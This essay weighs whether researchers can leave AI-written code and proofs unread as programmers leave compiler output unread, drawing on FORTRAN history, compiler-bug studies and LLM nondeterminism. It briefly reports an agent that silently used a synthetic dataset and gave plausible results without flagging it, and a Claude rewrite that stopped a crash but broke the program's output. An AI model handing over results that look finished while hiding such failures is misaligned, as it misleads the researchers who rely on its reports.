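# AI-assisted research compared with high-level programming: when machine-generated detail can go unread

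## The comparison and what it claims

Programmers using a high-level language such as Python write in a notation made for people, and other software translates it into the instructions a processor carries out. Very few programmers ever look at those instructions. AI systems now write much of the code behind scientific results and, increasingly, the derivations and proofs. Some researchers therefore expect scientists to rely every day, as programmers do, on detail that has to be right but that they never read.

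Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who study the theory of machine learning, drew the comparison in *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, a March 2026 essay for Amazon Science. They recall that most software engineers stopped writing the processor's own instructions by hand after the early 1960s, when high-level languages spread along with compilers, which translate programs into those instructions. They hope AI will let researchers likewise "operate at a higher level of abstraction" and put their effort into choosing and modelling problems. But they add that the best programmers still understood enough about compilers to reason about whether a program was correct and how fast it would run. For example, a columnist in acmqueue, a magazine for working programmers, last wrote processor instructions by hand 30 years ago and still uses the lessons to track down difficult bugs.

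Kearns and Roth claim less than the comparison might suggest. Their hope is about who writes the detail, and it leaves open whether anyone has to read it. They make the comparison while discussing how to train students, and they want AI to make arguments easier to "construct and check". They also estimate that perhaps three-quarters of AI proofs are correct, so somebody has to find the errors.

In *When Science Goes Agentic* (March 2026), Carlos Baquero, a professor of informatics at the University of Porto, predicts that people will inspect AI-written code about as often as they inspect compiler output, except where the stakes are high or where someone may be trying to deceive them. About a year earlier, in BLOG@CACM's *The Last Solo Programmers*, he wrote that AI code often missed the intended task unless the problem was "absolutely mundane", and that it took a programmer to notice. Perhaps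 the tools improved enough in that year to explain the change. But the later statement predicts what people will do, and they could stop reading code that they ought to read.

Nir Shavit, who teaches computer science at MIT, gives the boldest version of the comparison in MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026). He expects AI systems to drop human habits of clarity once they are trained to optimise code rather than just imitate it, as chess programs did when they began learning from games against themselves. People would then work with code objects "that we never need to read at all" and test them from outside, much as physicists test natural objects. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) makes the milder suggestion that mathematicians may not always follow every step of a proof, just as nobody today checks that a computer multiplied two large numbers correctly.

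### One small task at three levels

Suppose a botanist has a file, `growth.csv`, with the height of a plant on various days, and wants to know how fast the plant grew. The botanist could ask an AI system in English:

> Fit a straight line to height against day in growth.csv and tell me the slope.

The system might write this Python:

```python
import pandas as pd
import numpy as np

data = pd.read_csv("growth.csv").dropna()
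slope, intercept = np.polyfit(data["day"], data["height"], 1)
print(slope)
```

Beneath the Python there is only arithmetic on columns of numbers. For *n* rows, with days *x* and heights *y*, the textbook formula is

slope = (n Σxy − Σx Σy) / (n Σx² − (Σx)²)

One of its sums, Σxy, multiplies each day by the matching height and adds up the products. On a common family of processors the loop for that sum could look like this:

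```
.loop:
    movsd  xmm1, [rdi + rax*8]   ; fetch the next day
    mulsd  xmm1, [rsi + rax*8]   ; multiply it by the matching height
    addsd  xmm0, xmm1            ; add the product to the running total
    inc    rax                   ; move to the next row
    cmp    rax, rdx              ; compare with the number of rows
    jne    .loop                 ; if rows remain, go round again
```

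This last listing is in *assembly language*, a readable notation for the instructions a processor carries out. A *compiler* is a program that translates code in a high-level language into such instructions. Python instead uses a program called an *interpreter*, which works through the code as it runs and passes the heavy arithmetic to routines already compiled from a language such as C. The `polyfit` routine also uses a more elaborate method than the textbook formula, but the botanist can ignore all these details.

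An *abstraction layer*, such as Python, lets people work without knowing how the level below does its job. This saves effort even for experts. According to *Many can write faster asm than the compiler, yet don't. Why?*, splicing assembly into a C program means "maintaining two mental models", one for the C code and one for the state of the processor's registers and memory.

The comparison treats the English request as one more layer on top, but the program's call to `.dropna()` does something the botanist didn't ask for. It discards every row with a blank in any column. If the file has a notes column that the observer filled in only on some days, the program throws away every day without a note and still prints a slope, with no warning. The botanist could have found the problem by reading the Python, but not by reading the assembly, because the loop there adds up whatever rows it receives.

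A *specification* states what a program, analysis or proof should do or show. The botanist's request is a loose specification. A tighter one would tell the system to drop a row only when the day or the height is missing, and to report how many rows remain. *Agentic scientist*, a guide for researchers who work with AI, recommends writing such rules into a standing instructions file, which should specify the statistical test, forbid dropping rows silently, and require the system to always report the number of observations.

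An *agent* is a language model that works in steps with tools. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes it as a system that has a goal and the means to pursue it, and that can plan, divide up the work, and correct its errors. How much of the work a person sees depends on how much they delegate. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) sets out five levels, from no AI at all to fully autonomous research loops. At Level 1 the AI writes code but does not run it, so the researcher at least has to handle it. By Level 3 an agent reads and edits files, runs commands, and revises its work based on the results, so the botanist can receive a slope without opening the program.

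That leaves the *log*, the step-by-step record of what the agent did to reach its result. Someone who read it might learn that the agent added `.dropna()` because its first attempt failed on a blank height.

### What counts as low-level detail in research

Low-level detail is whatever lies beneath a stated result. In research it includes:

- the code of an analysis or simulation, with its default settings
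- data handling: which file the program opened, which rows it kept, how it converted units
- choices that seldom reach the main text of a paper, such as the seed for a random-number generator
- the algebra between the first and last lines of a derivation
- the lines of a proof under the statement of a theorem
- the agent's log

Some of this detail is as routine as the assembly loop. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) calls coding "the mechanical translation" of concepts into syntax, which is close to what a compiler does. Other items on the list determine what the result means. In two of the eleven experiments in *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026), the agent misidentified the dataset files or used a synthetic dataset, and it produced plausible results without flagging that anything needed checking. Li, Rubinsteyn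 and colleagues make the same point about scientific software in general in *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*. They write that errors in software, databases and workflows have undermined published conclusions, so "implementation details can become methodological risks". The list therefore doesn't divide neatly into safe and unsafe items, because even a detail as low-level as a wrong file name can invalidate a paper's findings.

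### A prediction, a permission and a claim of no loss

People who compare AI-assisted research with high-level programming tend to conflate three claims: that researchers will stop reading low-level detail, that they may reasonably stop, and, most ambitiously, that science loses nothing when they do.

The prediction could come true whether or not the practice is a good idea, and it partly describes what people already do. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) traces the practice to "vibe coding", Andrej Karpathy's 2025 name for stating an intention in ordinary language and letting a model write the code. It suggests that many researchers were working this way before it had a name, and it likens AI under human direction to the statistical software they already use. Some detail also went unread before AI. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age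 of AI*, point out that papers in some fields of mathematics routinely exceed a hundred pages, and that referees do not always check them line by line unless the result is especially important.

Leaving machine-generated detail unread needs an argument, because something else has to do the job that reading did. Addy Osmani, who writes about software engineering, used to advise programmers to review every line of AI-written code. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) withdraws that advice on the conditions that every change still gets some review, a person owns the decision to ship it, and whatever replaces reading earns the trust that reading used to provide.

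Mathematicians have long had a partial substitute for checking every step. Klowden and Tao call it "smell", an experienced reader's sense of whether an argument is sound before going through the details. It has worked tolerably well because people who lack good intuition tend to write proofs with visible faults. AI-written mathematics can look flawless and still contain elementary mistakes, so smell may fail on the very material that tempts people to rely on it. Using any substitute may also take expertise. *Ten Simple Rules* warns that "You can't effectively guide or review what you don't understand" and recommends that researchers first be fluent in at least one programming language. By that standard, a scientist might be able to leave most code unread, but would need to learn to read it first.

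Whether science loses anything when machine-generated detail goes unread depends partly on what science is for. *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (Goedecke, 2026) quotes a declaration, signed by almost five thousand mathematicians, including twenty-five Fields medalists, that solving problems is only a means to "the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight". On that view, a correct proof that no one understands mostly fails to serve its purpose, though someone who wants the theorem for an application may not care whether anyone understands the proof.

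Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, notes that mathematicians disagree about this. Some value understanding most, while others value the contest, the joy of the work, teaching or applications. His own worry is more political. He argues that people cannot govern a world in which machines do most of the thinking if everyone "defers blindly to automated outputs", so society needs many people who can follow the mathematics. *Math after AI* is more hopeful about understanding. Abstraction already packs centuries of physics into an undergraduate course, and the paper expects AI to compress its own findings in the same way. Readers would then lose some of the steps but keep the ideas. This is plausible for a theory with good concepts, but it is harder to see how it would work for a long calculation that has no compact explanation.

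### The argument as numbered steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument formally. A version strong enough to support both the permission to leave detail unread and the claim that nothing is lost by doing so would run roughly as follows.

1. Most programmers stopped reading what compilers produce, and their programs were no worse for it.
2. They could stop because the source code settled what the processor's instructions had to do, and because compilers departed from it so rarely, or testing caught the departures so well, that reading would have turned up almost nothing.
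3. AI agents can produce the code, derivation or proof that a researcher's request calls for.
4. The request settles everything about that detail that could change the conclusion.
5. When the detail departs from the request, some check other than reading finds the departure at least as reliably as a competent reader would.
6. So researchers may reasonably leave the detail unread.
7. Reading the detail gives science nothing else it needs, or something else supplies it.
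8. So science loses nothing when researchers stop.

The argument does not strictly need the history in steps 1 and 2. If agents can do the work, the request specifies what matters, and a good check exists, then reading the machine-generated detail is unnecessary, whatever happened with compilers. The history is useful as the best-known case in which people safely stopped reading such detail, but it could mislead if step 2 is wrong about why they could.

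Step 3, on what agents can produce, looks like the safest of the remaining steps. Braverman's essay starts from AI proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Agents still fail at many tasks, but lack of ability is no longer the obvious objection to the comparison.

The argument depends mostly on steps 4 and 5. The botanist's request failed step 4 because it left open how to treat blank cells, and the answer depended on that. A defender can fairly reply that the botanist should have written a better specification, but at some point a specification that covers every such case becomes about as long as the program and has to be read just as carefully.

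Step 5 requires the substitute only to match a competent human reader, who also misses things, so a check with known gaps could still pass. Who or what does the checking still matters a great deal. Shavit expects people to establish correctness with AI tools that they trust. He compares present-day trust in programmers to farmers who balance a pig against a pile of rocks and then guess what a rock weighs, and says AI-generated code will be similar. He seems relaxed about this, but his comparison also describes the problem well, because trust in the checker has to come from some measurement that does not itself rest on a guess.

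Li and colleagues give a more concrete answer from eight software projects. Agents did best where people could compare the output with an *external reference*, an independent standard such as an older program, a known answer or a test set. The agents' own judgement that they had finished was unreliable. In seven of the eight projects, people moved their effort from writing code to specifying the problem, designing the tests and interpreting discrepancies.

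The steps can hold in one kind of work and fail in another. One group in Li and colleagues' collection rebuilt the inner workings of MHCflurry, a program used in immunology, and changed nearly 10,000 lines. They compared the new version's predictions with the old version's, and the two agreed within small tolerances. A botanist with one file and no earlier estimate of the slope has no similar reference to check against.

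## How programmers stopped reading compiled code

In 1954 John Backus and a few colleagues at IBM began work on FORTRAN, a language close to ordinary algebra, and on a compiler to translate it for the company's new 704 computer. Almost all programmers then wrote in machine or assembly language. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) said it was hard to convey to later readers how strongly programmers had doubted that a machine could produce such code well.

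### A doubt about speed

When Backus and two colleagues toured IBM's customers in late 1954 and early 1955, most listeners didn't believe that FORTRAN would produce efficient programs. The doubters had tried earlier systems for "automatic programming", which slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten. Promoters had credited those systems with "almost human abilities" to understand what users wanted, but programmers who looked closer found clerical tools that were full of exceptions and hard to use. Some of the FORTRAN team's other promises also deserved doubt. Its 1954 report said that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". The team also kept expecting to finish the compiler in another six months, and finished it more than two years after the report.

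The 704 made the problem harder. Older machines had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, the kind that handles fractions and very large numbers. Programs spent most of their time doing it in software, so a little waste elsewhere went unnoticed. The 704 had the circuits and did this arithmetic about ten times faster, which made inefficiencies easy to notice. Backus believed users might well reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. His team therefore treated the language as the easy part, made it up as they went along, and put most of their effort into the compiler.

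A program that steps through a table of numbers stored column by column can calculate each entry's position from scratch, which takes a multiplication. A good programmer would notice that the next entry lies a fixed distance from the last and add that distance instead. The compiler had to find the loops where this shortcut was safe, and the number of cases to analyse grew exponentially with the number of dimensions in the table. Another part of the compiler simulated the program's flow to estimate how often each stretch would run. A later stage used those estimates to assign the 704's three index registers, which hold such positions, so that values were moved in and out of them as little as possible.

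The output surprised even the people who had built the compiler. In *Transcript of Presentation*, a 1978 talk, Backus said that the compiler often rearranged a program so radically that the team suspected an error, then studied the result carefully and realised it was correct. Early customers also read the output. Ryckman, who had supervised computer operations at General Motors Research, recalled in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that it was "great sport" to scan the compiled program and either marvel at the compiler or question its sanity.

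The first published measurement covered a single job. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) described a programmer who took a one-day course, then wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The programmer estimated that hand-coding would have taken three days, plus debugging, and would not have made the program appreciably faster. The paper acknowledged that a single case chosen by the system's developers seldom tells much.

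Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, gave better figures from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract and kept careful records. Each debugged instruction there cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with assembly language, and users generally found that the programs ran about as fast as hand-coded ones. At General Motors, according to Ryckman, programming effort fell by a factor of 5 to 10, and the total cost of a typical job, including computer time, fell by a factor of 2.5. These figures come from IBM and a satisfied customer, but the savings look too large to be explained by bias alone. None of the figures measures how often the compiler produced wrong instructions, and Ryckman mentions "many translation errors" only in passing.

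FORTRAN still spread quickly. IBM distributed the compiler in April 1957, and by the end of the year FORTRAN made up 40% of the load on General Motors' 704. A survey of 26 installations in April 1958 found that over half of them used it for more than half of their problems. By that autumn, it was producing more than half of the instructions for about 66 machines. When asked why a sceptical audience had accepted it so quickly, Backus replied in *Transcript of Question and Answer Section* that there were many reasons but "mainly it was economics". Programming and debugging had accounted for as much as three-quarters of the cost of running a computer. Users could check the savings and speed for themselves, and they adopted FORTRAN on that evidence before anyone had measured how reliably it translated.

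### Why they could stop looking

FORTRAN had a 51-page reference manual that defined the language. Of those pages, 21 described the language apart from input and output, and the manual gave the general form of each of the 32 types of statement, with examples. A programmer who got a strange result could look up what a statement was supposed to do and work out whether the mistake was in the program or the compiler. Someone who gives an agent a request in English has no such manual to consult.

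Programmers could also correct their own mistakes without reading the compiled code. In the 47-statement job, the first run gave a wrong answer. The programmer found the faulty FORTRAN statement by studying that answer, without tracing the program's steps or printing out the computer's memory. But a missing parenthesis produced a message about a "nonzero level reduction", which baffled beginners, and Backus conceded that the first release was weak at catching such mistakes. Modern debuggers do much better, because compilers can record which instructions came from which line of source code. A programmer can pause a running program at a chosen line and inspect its variables by name.

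Fixing the compiler's mistakes took cooperation between IBM and its customers. Every installation had the same compiler, and a compiler normally produces the same instructions each time from the same program. When a customer sent in a program that had gone wrong, the team in New York could therefore reproduce the error. Hal Stern of IBM collected the many telegrams, letters and phone calls reporting problems, passed each problem to whoever had written that part of the compiler, and sent correction cards to every installation. Each user therefore benefited from errors that others had run into first. This work kept the team busy until late summer 1957. A script that an agent writes for one analysis doesn't have many users to find its mistakes, so the botanist with the plant heights would have to find them alone.

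### How often compilers are wrong

Decades later, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) measured how often compilers mistranslate programs. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, they built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results, and compared the outputs. Correct compilers would all produce the same output, so any difference exposed a bug, and with three or more compilers the odd one out was probably at fault. The team could therefore find bugs without knowing the right output beforehand or reading the compiled code.

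This works only if each random program has a single correct meaning, which is hard to ensure. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of "undefined behaviour", such as adding two integers whose sum is too large to store, after which a program may do anything. In another 52 situations, the standard lets the compiler choose among several options. If a test program included any of these, two correct compilers could produce programs that behave differently. Csmith therefore analyses code as it generates it, discards unsafe pieces, and adds run-time checks. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number that summarises the final values of its variables.

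Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source ones. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu Linux mistranslated a comparison of 1 with 255, so the compiled program treated 1 as larger. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, meaning they were serious enough to hold up a release.

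The team also ran a million random programs through successive versions of GCC and LLVM, at five optimisation settings. The rates of silent mistranslation and other wrong-code errors were:

| Compiler | Oldest version tested | Worst version | Newest version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 0.0416% (3.0.0) | 0.0426% (4.1.0) | 0.0054% (4.5.0) |
| LLVM | 0.2058% (1.9) | 7.542% (2.4) | 0.0002% (2.8) |

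The newest LLVM erred about twice in a million tests, while a version released a few years earlier had erred about once in thirteen. Upgrading could also make a compiler much worse. These rates are hard to apply to ordinary programs. Csmith combines language features in ways that people seldom do, which probably inflates the figures, but developers had already fixed many of the bugs it found, which makes the newest versions look better. At least some of the bugs mattered in practice, because on eight occasions application developers independently ran into and reported a mistranslation that Csmith had also found.

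The compilers' standard test suites had missed these bugs, although the suites ran about three-quarters of the lines in each compiler. Adding 10,000 random programs raised the share of GCC's lines that ran only from 75.13% to 75.58%. Evidently a line can run during a test and still contain a bug that appears only under a rare combination of conditions.

Comparing outputs also relies on compilers making different mistakes. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, which they suggest is because the compilers represent programs differently internally. They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which people independently wrote versions of the same program that shared a substantial number of errors. Agreement between two programs is therefore weaker evidence that they are correct if both could have gone wrong in the same way.

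The Csmith tests found errors in the optimising stages of every compiler except CompCert, which compiles a large subset of C. CompCert's developers had proved that its translation preserves a program's meaning, using a *proof assistant*, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Csmith still found six mistranslations in the stage that first reads the C code, which the proof did not cover. It also exposed a gap in CompCert's description of the processor, which allowed a number too large for its slot in an instruction. The assembler, the next program in the chain, caught that error. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover some of the code where the first bugs had appeared. After about six years of processor time, the testers could find no mistranslation in the version then under development.

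Later work found much the same. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) examined the parts of CompCert that users must trust without proof. None of the known problems were in the proved parts, and most were at the very end of compilation, where ordinary code expands and prints the assembly instructions. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) describes one such bug, in which CompCert printed a rarely used instruction in the wrong order. Nobody had proved anything about the printing step, perhaps because it seemed dull.

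The mainstream compilers have no such proof, and testers still find errors in them. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 bugs from a 72-hour campaign against GCC and LLVM. Only 48 of these came from programs valid enough to compile, and many of the 122 were crashes, which users are unlikely to miss. *GapForge* (2026) found only 12 failures, but four were silent mistranslations, one in GCC and three in LLVM. One of the LLVM errors occurred only when code combined nested conditions on the same integer with operations on its individual bits. Few scientists write code like that by hand, though programs that generate C might.

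### Where programmers still read assembly

Programmers call a layer *leaky* when its hidden workings sometimes affect the people who use it. Compilers leak in several well-known places, and programmers never stopped reading the compiled code in those places.

Embedded systems are the computers inside other machines, such as pacemakers. An embedded program may read the same memory address twice and expect different values, because a sensor has written to it in between. A compiler would normally delete the second read as redundant, so C programmers mark such memory as `volatile`, which forbids the deletion. Yang and colleagues had found in earlier work that compilers sometimes mistranslated reads and writes of volatile memory anyway. Moving them into small helper functions avoided many of the errors, but a programmer who must be certain that the second read is there will still look at the compiled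 instructions. The team also warned that people who write embedded code or operating-system kernels use compilers in ways that ordinary users have not tested, and can meet compiler bugs "quite frequently".

Where a failure could be catastrophic, engineers may prefer a proof that the compiler is correct to reading the compiled code. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants that generates C code from diagrams and compiles it with CompCert, a compiler that has such a proof. The system's designers strictly avoid CompCert's extensions because the proof does not cover them.

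Programmers also read compiled code when they need speed. Backus and Heising (1964) reported in *FORTRAN* that users usually got programs that compared well with hand-coded ones, as long as they wrote their loops with FORTRAN's own loop statement and avoided wasted steps. So users still had to know a little about how the compiler worked. FORTRAN III, which Backus's colleague Irving Ziller completed in the winter of 1958–59, even let programmers mix machine instructions with FORTRAN statements. People who tune a heavily used loop today still inspect the compiled version, for instance to see whether it processes several numbers at once. They can find out that a loop is slow by timing it, but they may need to read the assembly to find out why.

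Cryptography is a stranger case, because there the compiler can do its job perfectly and still cause harm. If a program takes slightly longer when a bit of a secret key is 1 than when it is 0, an attacker who can time it may recover the key. Cryptographers therefore write *constant-time* code, whose running time does not depend on the secret. To choose between two values, for example, they avoid an ordinary "if" and write something like this in C:

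```c
/* give a if the secret bit is 1, b if it is 0 */
uint32_t mask = -(bit & 1);
return (a & mask) | (b & ~mask);
```

The program carries out the same operations whatever the bit is, but a compiler may recognise the pattern and replace it with a conditional jump, whose timing can depend on the bit. The answer stays the same, so the compiler has made no mistake under the C standard, which defines a program's meaning by its effects, such as what it prints, and not by how long it takes. Testing the answers would not reveal the problem, so cryptographers inspect the compiled code, measure its timing, or write the sensitive part in assembly themselves.

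Undefined behaviour causes similar trouble. Yang and colleagues mention a case from Google's Native Client, software for running untrusted code safely. A routine tidying of the source introduced a shift by 32 places on a machine with 32-bit integers. C leaves such a shift undefined, so the compiler turned a safety check into an instruction that does nothing. A reviewer reading the source could still have believed that the check was there.

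### Thompson's corrupted compiler

These are all accidents or misunderstandings, but a compiler can also be made to mistranslate code on purpose. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described such a C compiler in 1984 in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the lecture he gave on receiving the Turing Award. According to the passage that LeFebvre (1985) copied out for other Unix users in *Trojan horses*, the compiler recognised the source code of the Unix login program and mistranslated it, so that the resulting program would accept either the user's own password or one that Thompson knew.

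Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted the first trap, so Thompson added a second. People often use an existing compiler to compile its next version. Whenever the corrupted compiler recognised its own source code, it inserted both traps into the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the traps from the source, and each new version compiled this way would still be corrupted.

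A reviewer could study every line of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. Thompson's moral, reprinted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), was that "No amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from code they cannot trust. Someone who looked in the right place could still find the traps in the compiled instructions, but Thompson warned that an attacker could hide them at a lower level, even in the processor's microcode. He suggested that it might matter more to trust the people who wrote the software.

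Programmers do have a partial defence that requires no reading of the compiled code. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) describes it:

1. Take the source code of the suspect compiler and compile it with a second, unrelated compiler.
2. Use the compiler that this produces to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

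If the suspect compiler has no hidden trap and its output is repeatable, the two should be identical. A trap would make them differ, unless the second compiler contained the same one. The method shows that the compiler matches its source code, so someone still has to read that code to know it is harmless. It also needs a second compiler whose makers had no part in the attack, so it reduces the trust required but doesn't eliminate it.

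### Decades of tests

Researchers have tested compilers on randomised inputs since at least 1962, when one put random values in the data of COBOL programs. By 1970 others were generating whole programs at random. Csmith followed four decades later, and the 2026 bugs were in compilers that programmers had used daily for many years. Engineers who depend on a compiler tend to describe their trust in measured terms. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool that checks automatically generated C code. The tool relies on Clang, LLVM's C compiler, and the report acknowledges that a bug in Clang could undermine its conclusions. It calls the risk "mitigated" because Clang is well tested and the generated code keeps to a well-understood part of C. The developers plan to return to CompCert, which now supports more of the processors their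 users need.

Step 2 of the argument for leaving detail unread was that compilers were so reliable, or so well tested, that reading their output would have revealed almost no errors. This is roughly true of today's main compilers when they are used on ordinary programs. It was much less true in 1957, when General Motors moved 40% of its computing to FORTRAN within eight months even though the compiler made translation errors. The savings persuaded people to rely on the compiler, and decades of bug reports and tests then made it mostly reliable. Even now, people don't trust compilers to protect a cryptographer's secret key, and they don't extend that trust to the unproved parts of CompCert.

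## What a compiler guarantees and a language model does not

Programmers can leave compiled code unread because a correct compiler ensures that the compiled program does only what the source program allows. Computer scientists call this relation between the two programs *semantic preservation*. An English request and the code a model writes for it have no such relation. Critics of the comparison between AI and compilers agree on this but give different reasons for it, and the most common reason is probably the weakest.

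### Semantic preservation

Xavier Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* defines observable behaviour for CompCert, the compiler with a correctness proof. The definition covers a program's input and output, and whether the program finishes, runs forever, or "goes wrong", for example by reading past the end of an array. It doesn't cover the choice of registers or running time.

It might seem natural to require that the source and compiled programs have exactly the same behaviours, but that is too strict. C sometimes leaves open which of two expressions to evaluate first, and the compiler has to pick an order. A compiler may also delete a division by zero if nothing uses the result, and the compiled program then runs happily where the source would have gone wrong. Leroy therefore asks for less. For a source program S and compiled code C:

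if S cannot go wrong, then every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of S

The manual for CompCert puts this more loosely: the compiled code's behaviour "improves on" one that the source allows.

So if a programmer proves that something is true of every behaviour of the source, it is also true of the compiled program. CompCert translates a program in 14 stages, and the whole sequence preserves meaning because each stage does.

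The definition applies however the translation was produced. Leroy shows that an unproved compiler is as good as a proved one if a proved checker, called a *validator*, examines each translation and accepts only those that preserve meaning. No validator can recognise every correct translation, so it will reject some good code, but the only loss is time. A language model could in principle replace the unproved compiler, but the validator would still need a source text with a definite meaning to compare with the model's code.

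Most compilers have not been proven to preserve a program's meaning, but their developers aim for this, and users can report failures as bugs. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of research on language models and compilers, still finds a significant gap between the two, because models can introduce subtle bugs into code whose meaning a compiler would have to preserve.

### A one-line translation and a needless repair

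Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from a software security firm, tries to show the gap with a very small example. Its author asked three leading models of the time, all since superseded, to translate this C function into Python:

```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

All three gave the same answer:

```python
def increment(n: int) -> int:
    return n + 1
```

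According to the essay, the function's meaning has changed between C and Python. A C `int` usually has 32 bits, so it can't exceed 2,147,483,647. Adding one to that number is undefined behaviour in C. Python's integers grow as needed, so the Python function returns 2,147,483,648.

By Leroy's definition, though, the translation is correct. The two functions agree wherever the C version does not overflow, and where it does overflow it has gone wrong, so the definition requires nothing more of the translation. This conclusion depends on the definition of C. CompCert's definition gives overflow a fixed result, and if that result wraps round to −2,147,483,648, as it does on most machines, the Python is a mistranslation.

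The essay makes a better point about what the original programmer was relying on. Someone may have looked at the compiled code, seen the number wrap round, and used that behaviour elsewhere in the program. The one-line function wouldn't show this, so a careful human translator would have to ask, or read the code that calls the function.

The essay also describes a real failure involving Vendetect, its author's tool for finding code that one repository copied from another. A developer who suspected plagiarism ran the tool, and it crashed. Claude examined the error report, attributed the crash to a complicated recursive function (one that calls itself), and submitted a long, confident rewrite. Recursion in Python can exhaust the memory set aside for function calls, so the diagnosis was plausible even to the author, who was reviewing the change.

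After the rewrite, the crash was gone, but Vendetect's output was empty and its unit tests failed. The recursion had never been a danger, because its inputs kept it to a few levels. The developer's repository contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which the Mac's file system treats as the same name. Git, the program that manages the repository, had therefore reported an error, and Vendetect had passed it on in an alarming form.

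This is a single anecdote, and ordinary tests were enough to expose the bad repair. But it shows how a change can satisfy a request to stop a crash while breaking the program. The essay concludes that programmers can't stop reviewing code until they have tools that can prove a model's edit preserves the intended behaviour.

### Non-determinism

The usual objection to the comparison is that a compiler gives the same output every time and a language model doesn't. Birgitta Böckeler calls language models "inferrers" for this reason in *I still care about the code* (2025), written for the software consultancy Thoughtworks. She writes that a compiler takes structured input and produces repeatable, predictable output. In *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, Loukides (2024) borrows the programmer Kevlin Henney's description of a high-level language as a "repository of determinism", a text that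 specifies exactly what the computer will do.

A language model's answers to the same prompt vary a great deal in practice, even at "temperature 0", a setting that makes the model always choose the most probable next word or word fragment. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one model gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times at this setting with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The answers were identical for the first 102 words or fragments, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

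The answers differed because computers round decimal numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change a sum. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order. Each answer therefore depended on how many other people were using the server. When the researchers kept the order of addition constant, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. So companies could make their models repeatable if customers were willing to pay for it.

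Making a language model repeatable wouldn't help much with correctness, because it can repeat its mistakes. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* describes a hypothetical compiler that picks at random which register will hold each value. It would produce different instructions every time, but the program would still do what the source required, so programmers could go on ignoring the instructions.

Repeatability also helps with debugging. IBM's FORTRAN team could fix a customer's problem because they could reproduce it in New York. A program that a model has already written is usually repeatable too. The botanist's script, for example, drops the same rows each time it runs. But if someone asks the model to write the program again, the result may differ, and Loukides points out that setting the temperature to 0 doesn't prevent this once the prompt or the model changes. A programmer who corrects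 one line of C knows that the other lines keep their meaning, whereas correcting one sentence of a prompt may change the whole program.

Even writers who like the comparison give determinism a lot of weight. In *Agentic Coding*, Rizvi-Martel (2026) argues that agents are a new abstraction layer, but concedes that their output varies by chance from one request to the next. He writes that one can verify that a compiler works and then trust it on new inputs, because the mapping from source to output is fixed. But a fixed mapping isn't enough to justify that trust. The version of GCC that treated 1 as larger than 255 did so consistently, despite its success on other programs.

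Vivek Haldar's *But LLMs are not deterministic!* answers the objection in its title by noting that engineers routinely build systems from unreliable components. But engineers usually know how often those components fail and in what way. A newly written script has no such record, whereas compilers acquired one from many users over many years. Eline (2026) may be referring to this history in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* when calling mature compilers "artifacts of a software community".

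### Many programs fit one request

According to *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, the real difference is that "programming languages have semantics; prompts don't." The Java language has an 892-page specification. If a Java program behaves in a way that the specification rules out, the Java tools have a bug that someone can fix. When the botanist's script discards a day's measurement because the notes column is blank, it breaks no rule, because the request didn't say how to handle blank notes.

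Compilers also make choices, but the C standard lists the choices they may make, so a programmer can look them up and avoid depending on them. There is no such list for the choices an English request leaves open, and the person who wrote the request may not know about some of them.

Rizvi-Martel gives the example of a researcher who asks an agent for a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, that learns to copy sequences. The researcher wants to know whether a network trained on short sequences can handle longer ones. The agent has to decide how the network will represent the position of each item, which parts of the sequence it can see, and which of its errors count in training. "The code will run, but it won't be my experiment," he writes. When he specifies all these choices, along with the number of layers and the sequence lengths for training (1–20) and testing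 (21–40), the agent almost always gets it right.

He concludes that people still have to specify the design but can leave the implementation to the agent. This division is sensible when one knows which choices belong to the design. Rizvi-Martel specifies the position method because he knows it could affect the answer. The treatment of blank cells changed the botanist's slope, but the botanist would probably have called it an implementation detail.

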